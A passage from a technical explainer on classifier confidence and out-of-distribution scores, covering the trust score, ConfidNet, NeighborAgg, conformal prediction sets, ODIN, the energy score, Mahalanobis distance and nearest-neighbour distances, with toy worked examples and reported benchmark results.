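A difference in source can't explain these gaps, and misclassified images probably explain only a small part of them. EVA02-L gets 8.5% of ImageNet images wrong. If its MSP does 23 points worse on those images, as the MSP did in Krumpl and colleagues' study, they account for about 2 of the 9.8 points by which it trails. The near-tie that Yang and colleagues found on older convolutional networks therefore does not hold for all newer networks. The MSP is still a strong choice for finding a classifier's errors, but a good feature-based score can now do clearly better at finding new classes.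 Even that score accepts 65% of the new-class images on EVA02-L at the usual threshold.

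## The trust score: comparing a prediction with its nearest training examples

The MSP comes from the network's own output, so it is high even for a wrong prediction if the network assigns that prediction a high probability. The training examples can provide a separate check. If a network labels a photograph "cat" but the most similar training photographs are of dogs, there is reason to doubt the label. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea to define the trust score. Computing the score requires a set of labelled examples and the predicted class, but not the classifier's probabilities, so it also works for a system that outputs only a label.

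### How to compute it

1. For each training example, find its k-nearest-neighbour radius. This is the radius of the smallest ball around the example that contains k examples of its own class, counting the example itself. The radius is large where the class is sparse.
2. In each class, drop the fraction α of examples with the largest radii. These may be outliers or labelling mistakes. The examples that remain approximate the dense core of the class.
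3. For a new input, measure the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
4. Divide the second distance by the first:

trust score = (distance to the nearest other class) / (distance to the predicted class)

Suppose the toy classifier was trained on these examples. The trucks all lie far away and play no part.

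| Class | Features of the training examples | Radius for k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 1), (3, 1), (2, 2), (3, 2) | 1 each |
| Cat | (3, −2.5) | 3.5 |
| Dog | (2, −3), (2, −4), (3, −4), (4, −3), (4, −4) | 1 each |

The cat at (3, −2.5) sits among the dogs, perhaps because someone mislabelled a photograph of a dog. With α = 0.2, the filter drops one of the five cats, and it drops this one because it has the largest radius. The dogs all have a radius of 1, and the filter keeps ties, so it drops no dogs.

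A new photograph has features (3, −3), and the classifier predicts dog with a confidence of 0.998. The nearest dog is at distance 1 and the nearest remaining cat is at distance 4, so the trust score is 4. Without the filter, the nearest cat would have been the mislabelled one at distance 0.5, and the score would have been 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues fixed k at 10 and chose α by cross-validation, but found that neither setting mattered much. They note that the distances can be computed on raw inputs, features or logits, and that the average of each class could be used instead of its nearest example. Each choice gives different ratios, so a trust score of 4 computed on features means something different from a 4 computed on pixels.

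Later papers use the name "trust score" for unrelated numbers. *LiNC* (2026) uses it for a weight learned for each training label, *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) for a weighted sum of eight diagnostics of an answer, and *Conformalized Large-Scale Selective Inference with Informative and Trustworthy Prediction Sets* (2026) for any score for selecting predictions.

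### What the ratio leaves out

The trust score runs from 0 to infinity. It is 0 if the input coincides with a training example of another class and infinite if it coincides with a training example of the predicted class. The score is therefore uninformative for the training examples themselves, and testing it requires separate data. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one. With two classes, changing the prediction turns the score into its reciprocal, so an input that scores 0.5 when classified as a cat would score 2 when classified as a dog.

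| Distance to the predicted class | Distance to the nearest other class | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.01 |

In the first row, another class is twice as close as the predicted one, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction. The second row's score of 4.3 is less reassuring than it looks, because distances of 0.3 and 1.3 would give the same score. If most training cats lie about 0.3 from their nearest neighbour, an input at distance 0.3 is an ordinary cat, but an input at distance 3 is ten times further out and could easily be a horse.

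The third row shows an input very far from all the data. The two distances can never differ by more than the largest distance between any two training examples, so their ratio approaches 1 as the input moves away. An ordinary photograph on the border between cat and dog, at distances 1.00 and 1.01, has the same score. The trust score still behaves better than the MSP here, since Hein and colleagues proved that the MSP of a ReLU network rises towards 1 in almost every direction away from the data. A trust score threshold of 1.5 would reject both the input at distance 100 and the borderline photograph, but it would accept the horse at 4.3.

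A ratio of distances is therefore not inherently an OOD detector. Jiang and colleagues suggest using trust scores to monitor a deployed classifier for shifts in its inputs, but they don't test this in their experiments. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* that an input far from its neighbours in every class is likely to be out of distribution. Identifying such inputs requires the distances themselves, which nearest-neighbour OOD scores keep but the ratio discards.

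### The theorem behind the score

Jiang and colleagues prove a result that links the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable class given the input. No classifier has a lower error rate. Write ξ for the trust score, h(x) for the class predicted for input x, and h*(x) for the Bayes-optimal choice. With unlimited training data, and for a margin γ between 0 and 1 that depends on the data distribution:

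ξ < 1 − γ implies h(x) ≠ h*(x)

ξ > 1 / (1 − γ) implies h(x) = h*(x)

If γ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 implies that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, and a score above 1.25 implies that it agrees. The theorem implies neither for scores between 0.8 and 1.25, which include the score of the input at distances 100 and 101.

With a finite training set, the filter finds the dense core of each class only approximately. Let a be the true distance from x to the core of the nearest other class, b the true distance to the core of the predicted class, and ε the largest error in locating any core. The computed score is then at least (a − ε) / (b + ε), which a little algebra turns into

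a/b − (ε / (b + ε)) × (a/b + 1)

If the computed score is below 1 − γ by more than the correction subtracted here, the true ratio a/b must be below 1 − γ. The same argument, with a and b exchanged, applies to high scores. For a = 1, b = 2 and ε = 0.1, the correction is 0.07, which lowers the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.73, so a computed score of 0.5 still implies disagreement.

The theorem depends on two kinds of assumption, one of which concerns density. The examples of each class must lie mostly on a smooth surface, with a share of noise smaller than α, and the density must change in a regular way around the edge of the core. Under these conditions, ε shrinks as the training set grows, at a rate that depends on the dimension d of the surface and not on the number of features. The rate can still be very slow. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on ε shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2d)) for n examples,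 so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as much data when d is 2, and about a trillion times as much when d is 20.

The other assumption concerns class margins. If the distance from x to the core of class i is less than 1 − γ times the distance from x to the core of class j, then i must be the more probable class at x. The proof therefore assumes that relative closeness indicates the more probable class, and shows only that the computed distances are close enough to the true ones. The assumption is plausible for features from a network that has separated the classes, but doubtful for raw pixels, where two photographs of the same cat can be far apart.

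Even when every assumption holds, a high trust score does not imply a high probability that the prediction is right. Suppose a training set has 1,000 dogs, 900 tightly packed and 100 spread thinly over the area that contains all 110 cats. With α = 0.1, the filter drops those 100 dogs as outliers. The nearest remaining dog is far from this area, so a prediction of "cat" there gets a high trust score. The prediction also agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, because cats are slightly more common there, but it is right only 110 times in 210, or 52%. Where only trucks occur, a prediction of "truck" with the same score would always be right.

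Jiang and colleagues state explicitly that where even the best classifier often fails, the theorem shows only that the trust score can identify an unreasonable decision, not that it can predict errors. The guarantee is no use for an input from a new class, such as a horse, because the best classifier for cats, dogs and trucks is wrong about it too.

### Where it beat the classifier's own confidence

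Jiang and colleagues sorted test inputs by a score, kept those above a given percentile, and measured how many of the kept predictions were right. They also measured how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong. They ran both tests on five small standard datasets from the UCI repository, each with a neural network, a random forest and a logistic regression. The trust score beat the classifier's own confidence across these datasets and classifiers. It also beat a ratio of distances to the two closest classes, which ignores the classifier's prediction.

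When Jiang and colleagues trained a neural network for longer on a small dataset of handwritten digits, the trust score's advantage over confidence shrank as accuracy rose. On larger image datasets, they found that the trust score gave little or no improvement for convolutional networks with accuracies of 99.1% on MNIST, 95.5% on SVHN and 93.6% on CIFAR-10. They describe the result for CIFAR-100 as essentially negative even though accuracy was only 70.5%, so high accuracy can't be the whole explanation for the missing advantage.

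Jiang and colleagues left calibration methods out of these comparisons because they were testing how well a score ranks predictions, and they argued that calibration typically leaves the ranking unchanged, at least with two classes. That is a good reason not to report expected calibration error, which makes no sense for a score that can be 4.3 or 100. It is a weaker reason to leave out temperature scaling, which can reorder inputs when there are more than two classes. On a dataset of printed letters with 26 classes, Xiong and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised the failure-detection AUROC of a neural network's confidence from 90.7% to 93.8%, compared with 88.5% for the trust score.

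### ConfidNet, a learned alternative

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) tested the trust score against a method that learns a confidence score from the features. This method starts from the true class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Suppose the toy classifier outputs (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) for cat, dog and truck. The true class probability is 0.844 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.114 if it shows a dog. The MSP is 0.844 in both cases.

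A true class probability above 1/2 means the prediction is right, because no other class can have more. With K classes, a value below 1/K means the prediction is wrong, because some other class must have more. Between 1/K and 1/2, a prediction can be right or wrong. For example, suppose the first two probabilities in an output are for cat and dog. An output of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) for a cat is right, with a true class probability of 0.45, while (0.52, 0.46, 0.02) for a dog is wrong, with a true class probability of 0.46. Corbière and colleagues report that the values for right and wrong predictions overlapped very little in practice.

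Nobody knows the true class of a new input, so they trained a second network, ConfidNet, to predict this probability:

1. Train the classifier as usual and fix its weights.
2. Feed its features into five further layers that end in a single output between 0 and 1.
3. Train these layers on labelled images to minimize the squared difference between the output and the true class probability.
4. Make a separate copy of the classifier's earlier layers and adjust it together with the new ones. The original classifier, and so its predictions, stay the same.

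ConfidNet's output estimates the average probability that the classifier gives to the true class, because squared error is lowest when a network predicts the average of its target. This can differ from the probability that the classifier is right. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and 90% of similar photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. The true class probability is then 0.9 for 90% of them and 0.1 for the other 10%, which averages 0.82. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would output 0.82, even though the prediction "cat" is right 90% of the time.

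With two classes, if the classifier's probabilities p and 1 − p were always correct given the features, that average would be p² + (1 − p)². This rises with the MSP, so the ranking would not change. ConfidNet can therefore do better than the MSP with two classes only if the features contain information about errors that the classifier's probabilities miss.

Corbière and colleagues also tried training the second network to predict whether each prediction was right or wrong, using log loss, so that its output would estimate the probability of being right. This network ranked errors slightly worse, with an AUPR for errors of 48.0% on CIFAR-10, against 49.9% when trained on the true class probability. They suggest that the true class probability helps because it is a more detailed target than a yes or no, especially when errors are rare.

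The rarity of errors is also why they trained ConfidNet on the classifier's own training images. When they trained it on a held-out tenth of the data instead, AUPR fell from 57.3% to 33.4% for a simple MNIST network, because the held-out set contained too few errors. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier made many errors on held-out images, the choice of training set made almost no difference.

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*, repeated the comparison over five runs. The table shows AUROC for failure detection.

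| Data and classifier | MSP | Trust score | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 92.9% | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 87.9% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 84.4% | 87.2% |

The trust score beat the MSP only for the simplest network, and by a margin well within the variation between runs. ConfidNet scored highest on every row, but never by more than 1.3 points over the MSP. Its lead was larger in AUPR, where it reached 53.7% on CIFAR-10 against 48.4% for the MSP and 41.8% for the trust score. In the 2019 paper, the trust score also did badly at labelling every pixel of a road scene, with an AUROC of 68.3% against 84.4% for the MSP. That comparison was not quite fair, because searching all training pixels would have taken too long and the trust score was computed from a small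 random sample of them.

Corbière and colleagues attribute the trust score's weakness on larger images to the high number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions grows, distances between random points become more alike relative to their average. For points spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, the average distance is 0.52 in two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In 512 dimensions, the average is 9.2 and the standard deviation is still about 0.24, so ratios of these distances are close to 1 and contain little information.

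Real features are not spread evenly, though, and Jiang and colleagues had already reduced theirs to 20 dimensions without getting better results. Another possible explanation is that training makes distances between features reflect the same class differences as the logits, so an image's neighbours add little information to the classifier's output. Neither paper tests this, but it would fit the shrinking of the advantage with training on the small digits dataset.

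### Combining neighbours with the classifier's output

The trust score applies a fixed formula to two neighbours, one from the predicted class and one from the other classes. In 2022, Xiong and colleagues proposed NeighborAgg, which learns how to weigh several neighbours against the classifier's probabilities. For each class, it finds the K nearest training examples and turns each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d). Unlike a ratio, these similarities are all close to zero when the input is far from every training example. NeighborAgg multiplies the list of similarities and the list of class probabilities by learned weights and passes both through a small network. The network outputs a new probability for every class, and the new probability of the predicted class is the confidence score. Xiong and colleagues train the weights with log loss on held-out examples.

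NeighborAgg's output is therefore a class probability, trained with a proper scoring rule, and one could sensibly check its calibration. Xiong and colleagues compared the methods only by ranking. Their AUROCs for failure detection on three tabular datasets were:

| Data | Classifier | Own confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed letters | Logistic regression | 85.3% | 95.8% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
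| Printed letters | Random forest | 93.9% | 91.0% | 85.8% | 96.5% |
| Printed letters | Neural network | 90.7% | 88.5% | 79.9% | 95.0% |
| Satellite images | Logistic regression | 88.1% | 91.6% | 89.5% | 93.4% |
| Satellite images | Random forest | 90.3% | 88.5% | 85.1% | 91.2% |
| Satellite images | Neural network | 84.4% | 88.1% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Credit card defaults | Logistic regression | 65.2% | 61.6% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
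| Credit card defaults | Random forest | 68.9% | 59.7% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Credit card defaults | Neural network | 69.0% | 60.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

The trust score beat the classifier's confidence in three of the nine cases, a much less favourable result than Jiang and colleagues had reported for similar data. Its largest gain was for logistic regression on letters. Logistic regression can only separate classes with straight boundaries, so nearest neighbours can correct many of its mistakes. The trust score did worse than confidence for all three classifiers on credit card defaults, where people with similar records often behave differently. NeighborAgg, which combines the two, beat both in all nine cases. Its learned weights help to explain why. On the satellite data, it gave less weight to neighbours for the classes where it gave more weight to the classifier's output (correlation −0.90).

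On images, the trust score did better than it had for Corbière and colleagues. Its AUROC was 96.4% on MNIST, compared with 90.5% for confidence, and 87.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.7%. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were probably weaker here, which would fit the pattern that neighbours help most when the classifier makes many errors. NeighborAgg's AUROC was only half a point higher than the trust score's on CIFAR-10 and no higher on MNIST.

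*NObSP* (2026) also uses neighbours to judge predictions. Its "neighborhood class purity" is the share of an input's K nearest training examples that have the predicted label. If nine of the ten nearest examples are cats, a prediction of "cat" has a purity of 0.9. Unlike a trust score, purity is a rough estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. But it too ignores how far away the neighbours are, so a horse classified as a cat gets a purity of 1 if its ten nearest examples are all cats.

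*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its method looks up past questions similar to a new one and checks how often the model answered them correctly. A classifier combines these results with their distances from the new question and some simpler uncertainty scores, and outputs a probability that the new answer is correct.

Adding a distance to the MSP doesn't always help. *ShiftGuard* (2026) measured how far each input to a ten-class image classifier lies from the average features of its predicted class. Misclassified images lay farther out, at a mean standardized distance of 0.71 against 0.56 for correct ones, but the distance had an AUROC of only 82.2% for finding errors, compared with 92.3% for the MSP. When the paper added the distance to a combination of the MSP and entropy, a measure of how evenly the class probabilities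 are spread, AUROC fell from 92.3% to 88.1%. The combination was fixed, with no learned weights that could have reduced the influence of the weaker score. The distance also involved only the predicted class, whereas the trust score compares it with other classes.

Differences in scale are another obstacle. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) combines the MSP with the distance to the 100th nearest correctly classified example of the predicted class. The paper first converts both numbers to percentiles among correctly classified images, because the distance has no upper limit and its scale depends on the network.

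### Trust scores and prediction sets

A trust score can also be useful when it isn't used as the confidence score. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) uses it to decide how many classes a classifier should give as possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses these sets of classes so that a given share of the sets, say 90%, contain the true class. Papers on the subject call this share "coverage", but it is different from the share of inputs that a system answers, so "hit rate" is a clearer name.

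In the version Kaur and colleagues used, a class enters the set if the classes ranked above it have a total probability of at most q. For the output (0.844, 0.114, 0.042), these totals are 0 for cat, 0.844 for dog and 0.958 for truck. With q = 0.9, the set contains cat and dog. The value of q is chosen using labelled images held out from training, so that the sets reach a 90% hit rate.

That rate is only an average. If 90% of medical cases are easy and 10% are hard, sets that always contain the right diagnosis for the easy cases and never for the hard ones still reach 90%. Kaur and colleagues found that standard sets most often left out the true class when the classifier was confident but had ranked that class low. A better q would depend on both the confidence and that rank, but the rank can't be known without the true label, so they used the trust score instead. Their q is a fifth-degree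 polynomial in the MSP and the trust score, fitted on the held-out images, so that it can be larger for inputs whose true class standard sets tend to leave out.

The test divided images into groups, measured how far each group's hit rate was from 90% in percentage points, and averaged those differences over the groups. The long-tailed datasets in the table have very few training images for some classes. Each cell gives the result for the standard method first and the new one second.

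| Data | Gap, grouped by confidence and trust score | Gap, grouped by confidence and rank | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.35 / 4.37 | 33.12 / 23.66 | 4.3 / 22.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tailed | 4.47 / 2.21 | 19.92 / 17.09 | 50.4 / 58.6 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 5.78 / 4.38 | 25.58 / 22.09 | 14.2 / 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tailed | 5.55 / 1.72 | 13.23 / 11.75 | 43.5 / 37.1 |

The gaps by confidence and rank are the harder test, because the method does not use the rank. They shrank on all four datasets but remained large. On ImageNet, the method also increased the average number of classes a user would have to consider from four to 22. With a different rule that penalizes large sets, the average set on ImageNet grew only from 3.0 to 5.8 classes, and the gap by confidence and trust score still fell from 7.03 to 4.45. But the gap by confidence and rank widened slightly on long-tailed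 ImageNet and on Places365.

Kaur and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 114 skin conditions, to see whether it evened out the hit rate across skin types without using skin type as an input. The gap fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, a drop about the size of the standard error, so the benefit on this task is uncertain.

On the four large datasets, Spearman's correlation between the trust score and the rank of the true class was between −0.29 and −0.53. Pearson's correlation, which depends on the values themselves and not only their order, was between −0.02 and −0.14. Higher trust scores tended to go with better ranks, but the size of the score gave very little information about how good the rank was.

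## OOD scores from logits and features, and what each one assumes

OOD scores are meant to catch inputs that are far from all the training data, which the MSP and the trust score can both miss. ODIN and the energy score use the logits, while Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour use the features. The two distances get a minus sign here so that a higher score means a more familiar input for all four.

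### ODIN: a very high temperature and a small change to the input

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, made two changes to the MSP. They divided the logits by a temperature T of up to 1,000, and they altered each image slightly before scoring it:

1. Run the image x through the network, divide the logits by T, apply softmax and take the largest probability, S(x; T).
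2. Compute the gradient of log S with respect to the pixels, and shift every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T)).
3. Run the altered image through the network and compare S(x̃; T) with a threshold.

At a temperature of 1,000, the result no longer works as a probability. Here are two outputs of a ten-class network, without the change to the input:

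| Logits | S at T = 1 | S at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, …, 0) | 0.9996 | 0.1009 |
| (2, 0, …, 0) | 0.451 | 0.1002 |

A threshold of 0.1005 separates the two images, even though a score of 0.1009, read as a probability, would mean that the network was almost certainly wrong. Temperatures that calibrate a network are much lower than the one used here.

For large T, a Taylor expansion shows what the score measures. With K classes,

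S ≈ 1/K + (K − 1) / (K²T) × (average gap between the largest logit and the others)

The first row has an average gap of 10, which gives 0.1 + 9/100,000 × 10 = 0.1009. At a temperature of 1, the MSP depends mostly on the class with the second-highest logit, but at 1,000 all the classes count equally. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog. Its logit for "cat" is also high, which lowers the MSP, but its logits for vehicles are much lower, which keeps the average gap large. Their example of an OOD image has one high logit and nine others close together.

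To a first approximation, the change to the input raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for OOD images with the same S, so the change moves the two groups' scores apart. ODIN therefore assumes that familiar images have larger average gaps and larger gradients. Liang and colleagues observed both patterns, but training doesn't guarantee either.

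On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 for crops of TinyImageNet photographs from 34.7% to 4.3%, but on a Wide ResNet the drop was only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN barely helped when the new classes came from the same dataset as the known ones. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data, and FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. For TinyImageNet crops, the same network's FPR95 fell from 72.9% to 22.7%. Some of ODIN's large gains may therefore come from differences in how the datasets were made.

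ODIN was also tuned on data that a deployed system would lack. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, set aside for tuning, to choose T and ε. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this gives each OOD dataset in the benchmark its own ε, whereas a deployed system has to use one value for all inputs. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter, and *Generalized ODIN* proposes a way to choose ε without any OOD images. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) also notes that a user who receives only a model's outputs can apply the temperature but not the change to the input, which requires gradients.

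### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score with no settings to tune:

energy score = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits, and the energy is minus this score. A familiar input should therefore have a high energy score and low energy. For the toy cat photograph with logits (3, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 23.80 and the score is log 23.80 = 3.17.

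The sum inside the logarithm is also the denominator of the softmax. The MSP is exp(z_max) divided by that sum, so taking logarithms gives

log MSP = z_max − energy score

Adding the same number to every logit raises both terms on the right by that number and leaves the MSP unchanged:

| Logits | Largest logit | Energy score | log MSP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.24 | −0.24 | 0.787 |
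| (12, 10, 10) | 12 | 12.24 | −0.24 | 0.787 |

Liu and colleagues use this equation to explain why the MSP does badly. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The energy score exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, or 2.3 with ten classes, so in practice using it is similar to using the largest logit.

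A high temperature makes the energy score worse, although it helps ODIN. At temperature T the score is T · log Σ exp(z_k/T). For large T this approaches T · log K plus the average logit, so the largest logit counts no more than any other. Liu and colleagues recommend leaving T at 1.

On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, averaged over six OOD datasets. Average AUROC rose by only one percentage point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets. However, *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the energy score had the higher FPR95 on near inputs (61.3% against 48.2%) and on far inputs (41.7% against 31.7%).

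### Does the energy score measure density?

Liu and colleagues describe the energy score as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". If so, a low score would mean that such an input is rare in the training distribution. The argument treats exp(z_k(x)) / Z as the joint density of image x and class k, where Z is whatever constant makes the total equal 1. Adding up over the classes gives

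log p(x) = energy score − log Z

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the usual last step, that log Z can be ignored when ranking inputs because it is the same for all of them.

That step is correct, but the argument starts by assuming that the exponentials of the logits form a joint density, and ordinary training doesn't make them one. Log loss depends only on the class probabilities. Adding a number c(x) to all the logits for image x leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged, but changes the energy score by c(x). Unlike log Z, c(x) can differ between images. Suppose one network gives common photographs of cats the logits (12, 10, 10) and rare ones (2, 0, 0), and another network does the reverse. The two networks have the same loss on every image, but their energy scores rank the photographs in opposite orders.

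Liu and colleagues also argue that training pushes energy down for the training images. There is something to this. If a training step changed the logits of one image directly, its energy score would change in proportion to

(probability of the true class) − (sum of the squared class probabilities)

For class probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the change is 0.6 − 0.46 = +0.14 if the image shows the first class and 0.3 − 0.46 = −0.16 if it shows the second. The change is never negative for an image that the network classifies correctly, and by the end of training the network classifies most images correctly. This is a reason to expect familiar images to have high energy scores. But the size of the change depends on how hard an image is to classify, which is different from how common such images are.

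The usual training procedure also removes most of the freedom in c(x), though in a way that doesn't support the density claim. For each training image, the gradient descent updates to the class weights sum to exactly zero across classes, and weight decay shrinks the weights' initial sum. By the end of training, the logits of any input should therefore average close to zero. When they average exactly zero, the energy score equals minus the average of the log class probabilities. In such a network, the logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) could not both occur, and the energy score would be another summary of the class probabilities that the MSP uses.

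Even a real density probably wouldn't work better. JEM is a classifier trained so that its logits represent a joint density. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, JEM's density had an AUROC of only 0.67 for detecting house numbers, while its MSP had 0.89 and the energy score of an ordinary network had 0.91. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) suggests why. An ideal classifier trained to distinguish real images from uniform noise outputs p(x) / (p(x) + λ), where λ depends on the share of noise. This output rises with p(x), so it ranks images exactly as the density does. Scoring images by density is therefore equivalent to detecting noise, and there is little reason to expect a noise detector to be good at recognizing photographs of new classes.

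The energy score often ranks inputs well, but a value such as 12.24 has no meaning apart from the network that produced it.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a simple statistical model to the features. It assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes have the same covariance, meaning the same spread in every direction:

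1. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c.
2. Subtract from each training image the average of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new input with features f, compute the squared distance (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) to each class.
4. Take the smallest squared distance, with a minus sign, as the score.

With a single feature, the squared distance is the squared difference from the class mean divided by the variance, so an input three standard deviations from that mean has a squared distance of 9.

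This model gives a class probability as well as an OOD score. Suppose it has one feature and two equally common classes, with means −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1. Their densities at x are proportional to exp(−(x + 2)²/2) and exp(−(x − 2)²/2). Dividing the second by the first gives exp(4x), so the probability of the right-hand class is 1 / (1 + exp(−4x)).

| Input | Probability of the right-hand class | Squared distance to the nearest class |
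|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 64 |

If the data come from these two classes, every number in the table is correct and the class probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If an input of 10 came from one of the classes, it would almost certainly be the right-hand one, because 10 is eight standard deviations from that class's mean and twelve from the other's. But the right-hand class produces a value of at least 10 less than once in 10¹⁵ draws, so the input probably came from somewhere else. An input of 0 is ambiguous but not unusual. A limit of 5.4 on the squared distance accepts 99% of the inputs from these classes, including 0, and rejects 10, whereas a threshold of 0.9 on the probability of the predicted class rejects 0 and accepts 10.

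Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by showing that if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They write that the features of a softmax classifier "might also" follow such a distribution. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian classes. If we multiply both densities in the example by the same symmetrical function of x and rescale them, their ratio is still exp(4x) and the class probabilities are unchanged, but the classes may be far from Gaussian. As with c(x) in the energy score, a classifier's probabilities determine how the classes compare with each other at a given input, but not how common that input is.

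Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the normality assumption and found that the features of each class failed a standard test. With thousands of examples, such a test can detect deviations too small to matter, so the shared covariance may be the bigger problem. Suppose two classes lie far apart, one with variance 0.25 and the other with variance 4, so that the shared variance is about 2.1. An input 2 away from the mean of the narrow class is four standard deviations out, but its squared distance, computed with the shared variance, is only 1.9. An input 4 away from the mean of the wide class is only two standard deviations out, but its squared distance is 7.5, so it would be rejected first even though it is more typical of its class.

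Giving each class its own covariance fixes this but creates two problems. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that the distance alone no longer ranks inputs by density, because the log density also includes a term for the size of each covariance. In addition, a class with fewer training images than features has a covariance matrix with no inverse, which a shared matrix avoids by pooling the images of all classes.

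Much of the Mahalanobis score's early success came from two additions: a change to the input like ODIN's and a weighted sum of distances from several layers. When Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 on house numbers, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, worse than ODIN's 13.5%. Both additions together reduced it to 3.6%. They fitted the layer weights on validation samples, but report that the method also worked well when tuned without OOD data.

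Training that pulls the features of each class closer together can make the Gaussian model slightly worse at OOD detection. Ray found this in 2026 with CenterLoss, which penalizes the distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. Accuracy improved, but average AUROC for OOD detection fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray's explanation is that very tight clusters also reduce the gaps between classes and distort the covariance.

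### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian model and measured distances to individual training images:

1. Divide each training image's feature vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute its distance to every training image, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th distance, with a minus sign, as the score.

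"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. The method ignores class labels and uses the distance to the kth nearest neighbor as its score, while the trust score is a ratio of distances.

The k-th-neighbour score still assumes that unfamiliar inputs are farther from their k-th neighbour than familiar ones. This can fail when some classes are denser than others. Suppose a typical dog is 0.1 from its k-th neighbour and a typical cat is 0.5 from its own. A fox whose k-th neighbour is a dog 0.3 away then scores as more familiar than a typical cat, so any threshold that accepts the cat also accepts the fox.

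Dividing by length has a drawback too. The toy features (2, 1) and (10, 5) both become (0.894, 0.447), so they get the same score even if no training image had features as long as the second. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found that the method worked poorly on an ordinary classifier's raw features and that normalization was key to its success. In their networks, feature direction was evidently a better sign of familiarity than feature length.

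On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance, 38.0% for energy and 38.4% for ODIN. The results varied widely between test sets. Mahalanobis distance misclassified 9.2% of house-number images as in-distribution, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbours, but for photographs of places the rates were 83.5% and 47.8%.

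### Newer networks and combined scores

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) compared 17 scores on five networks. The first two networks in the table classify CIFAR-100 images, and the other three classify ImageNet images. ViT and Swin are transformers, and the rest are convolutional networks. Each number is an AUROC averaged over eight OOD datasets.

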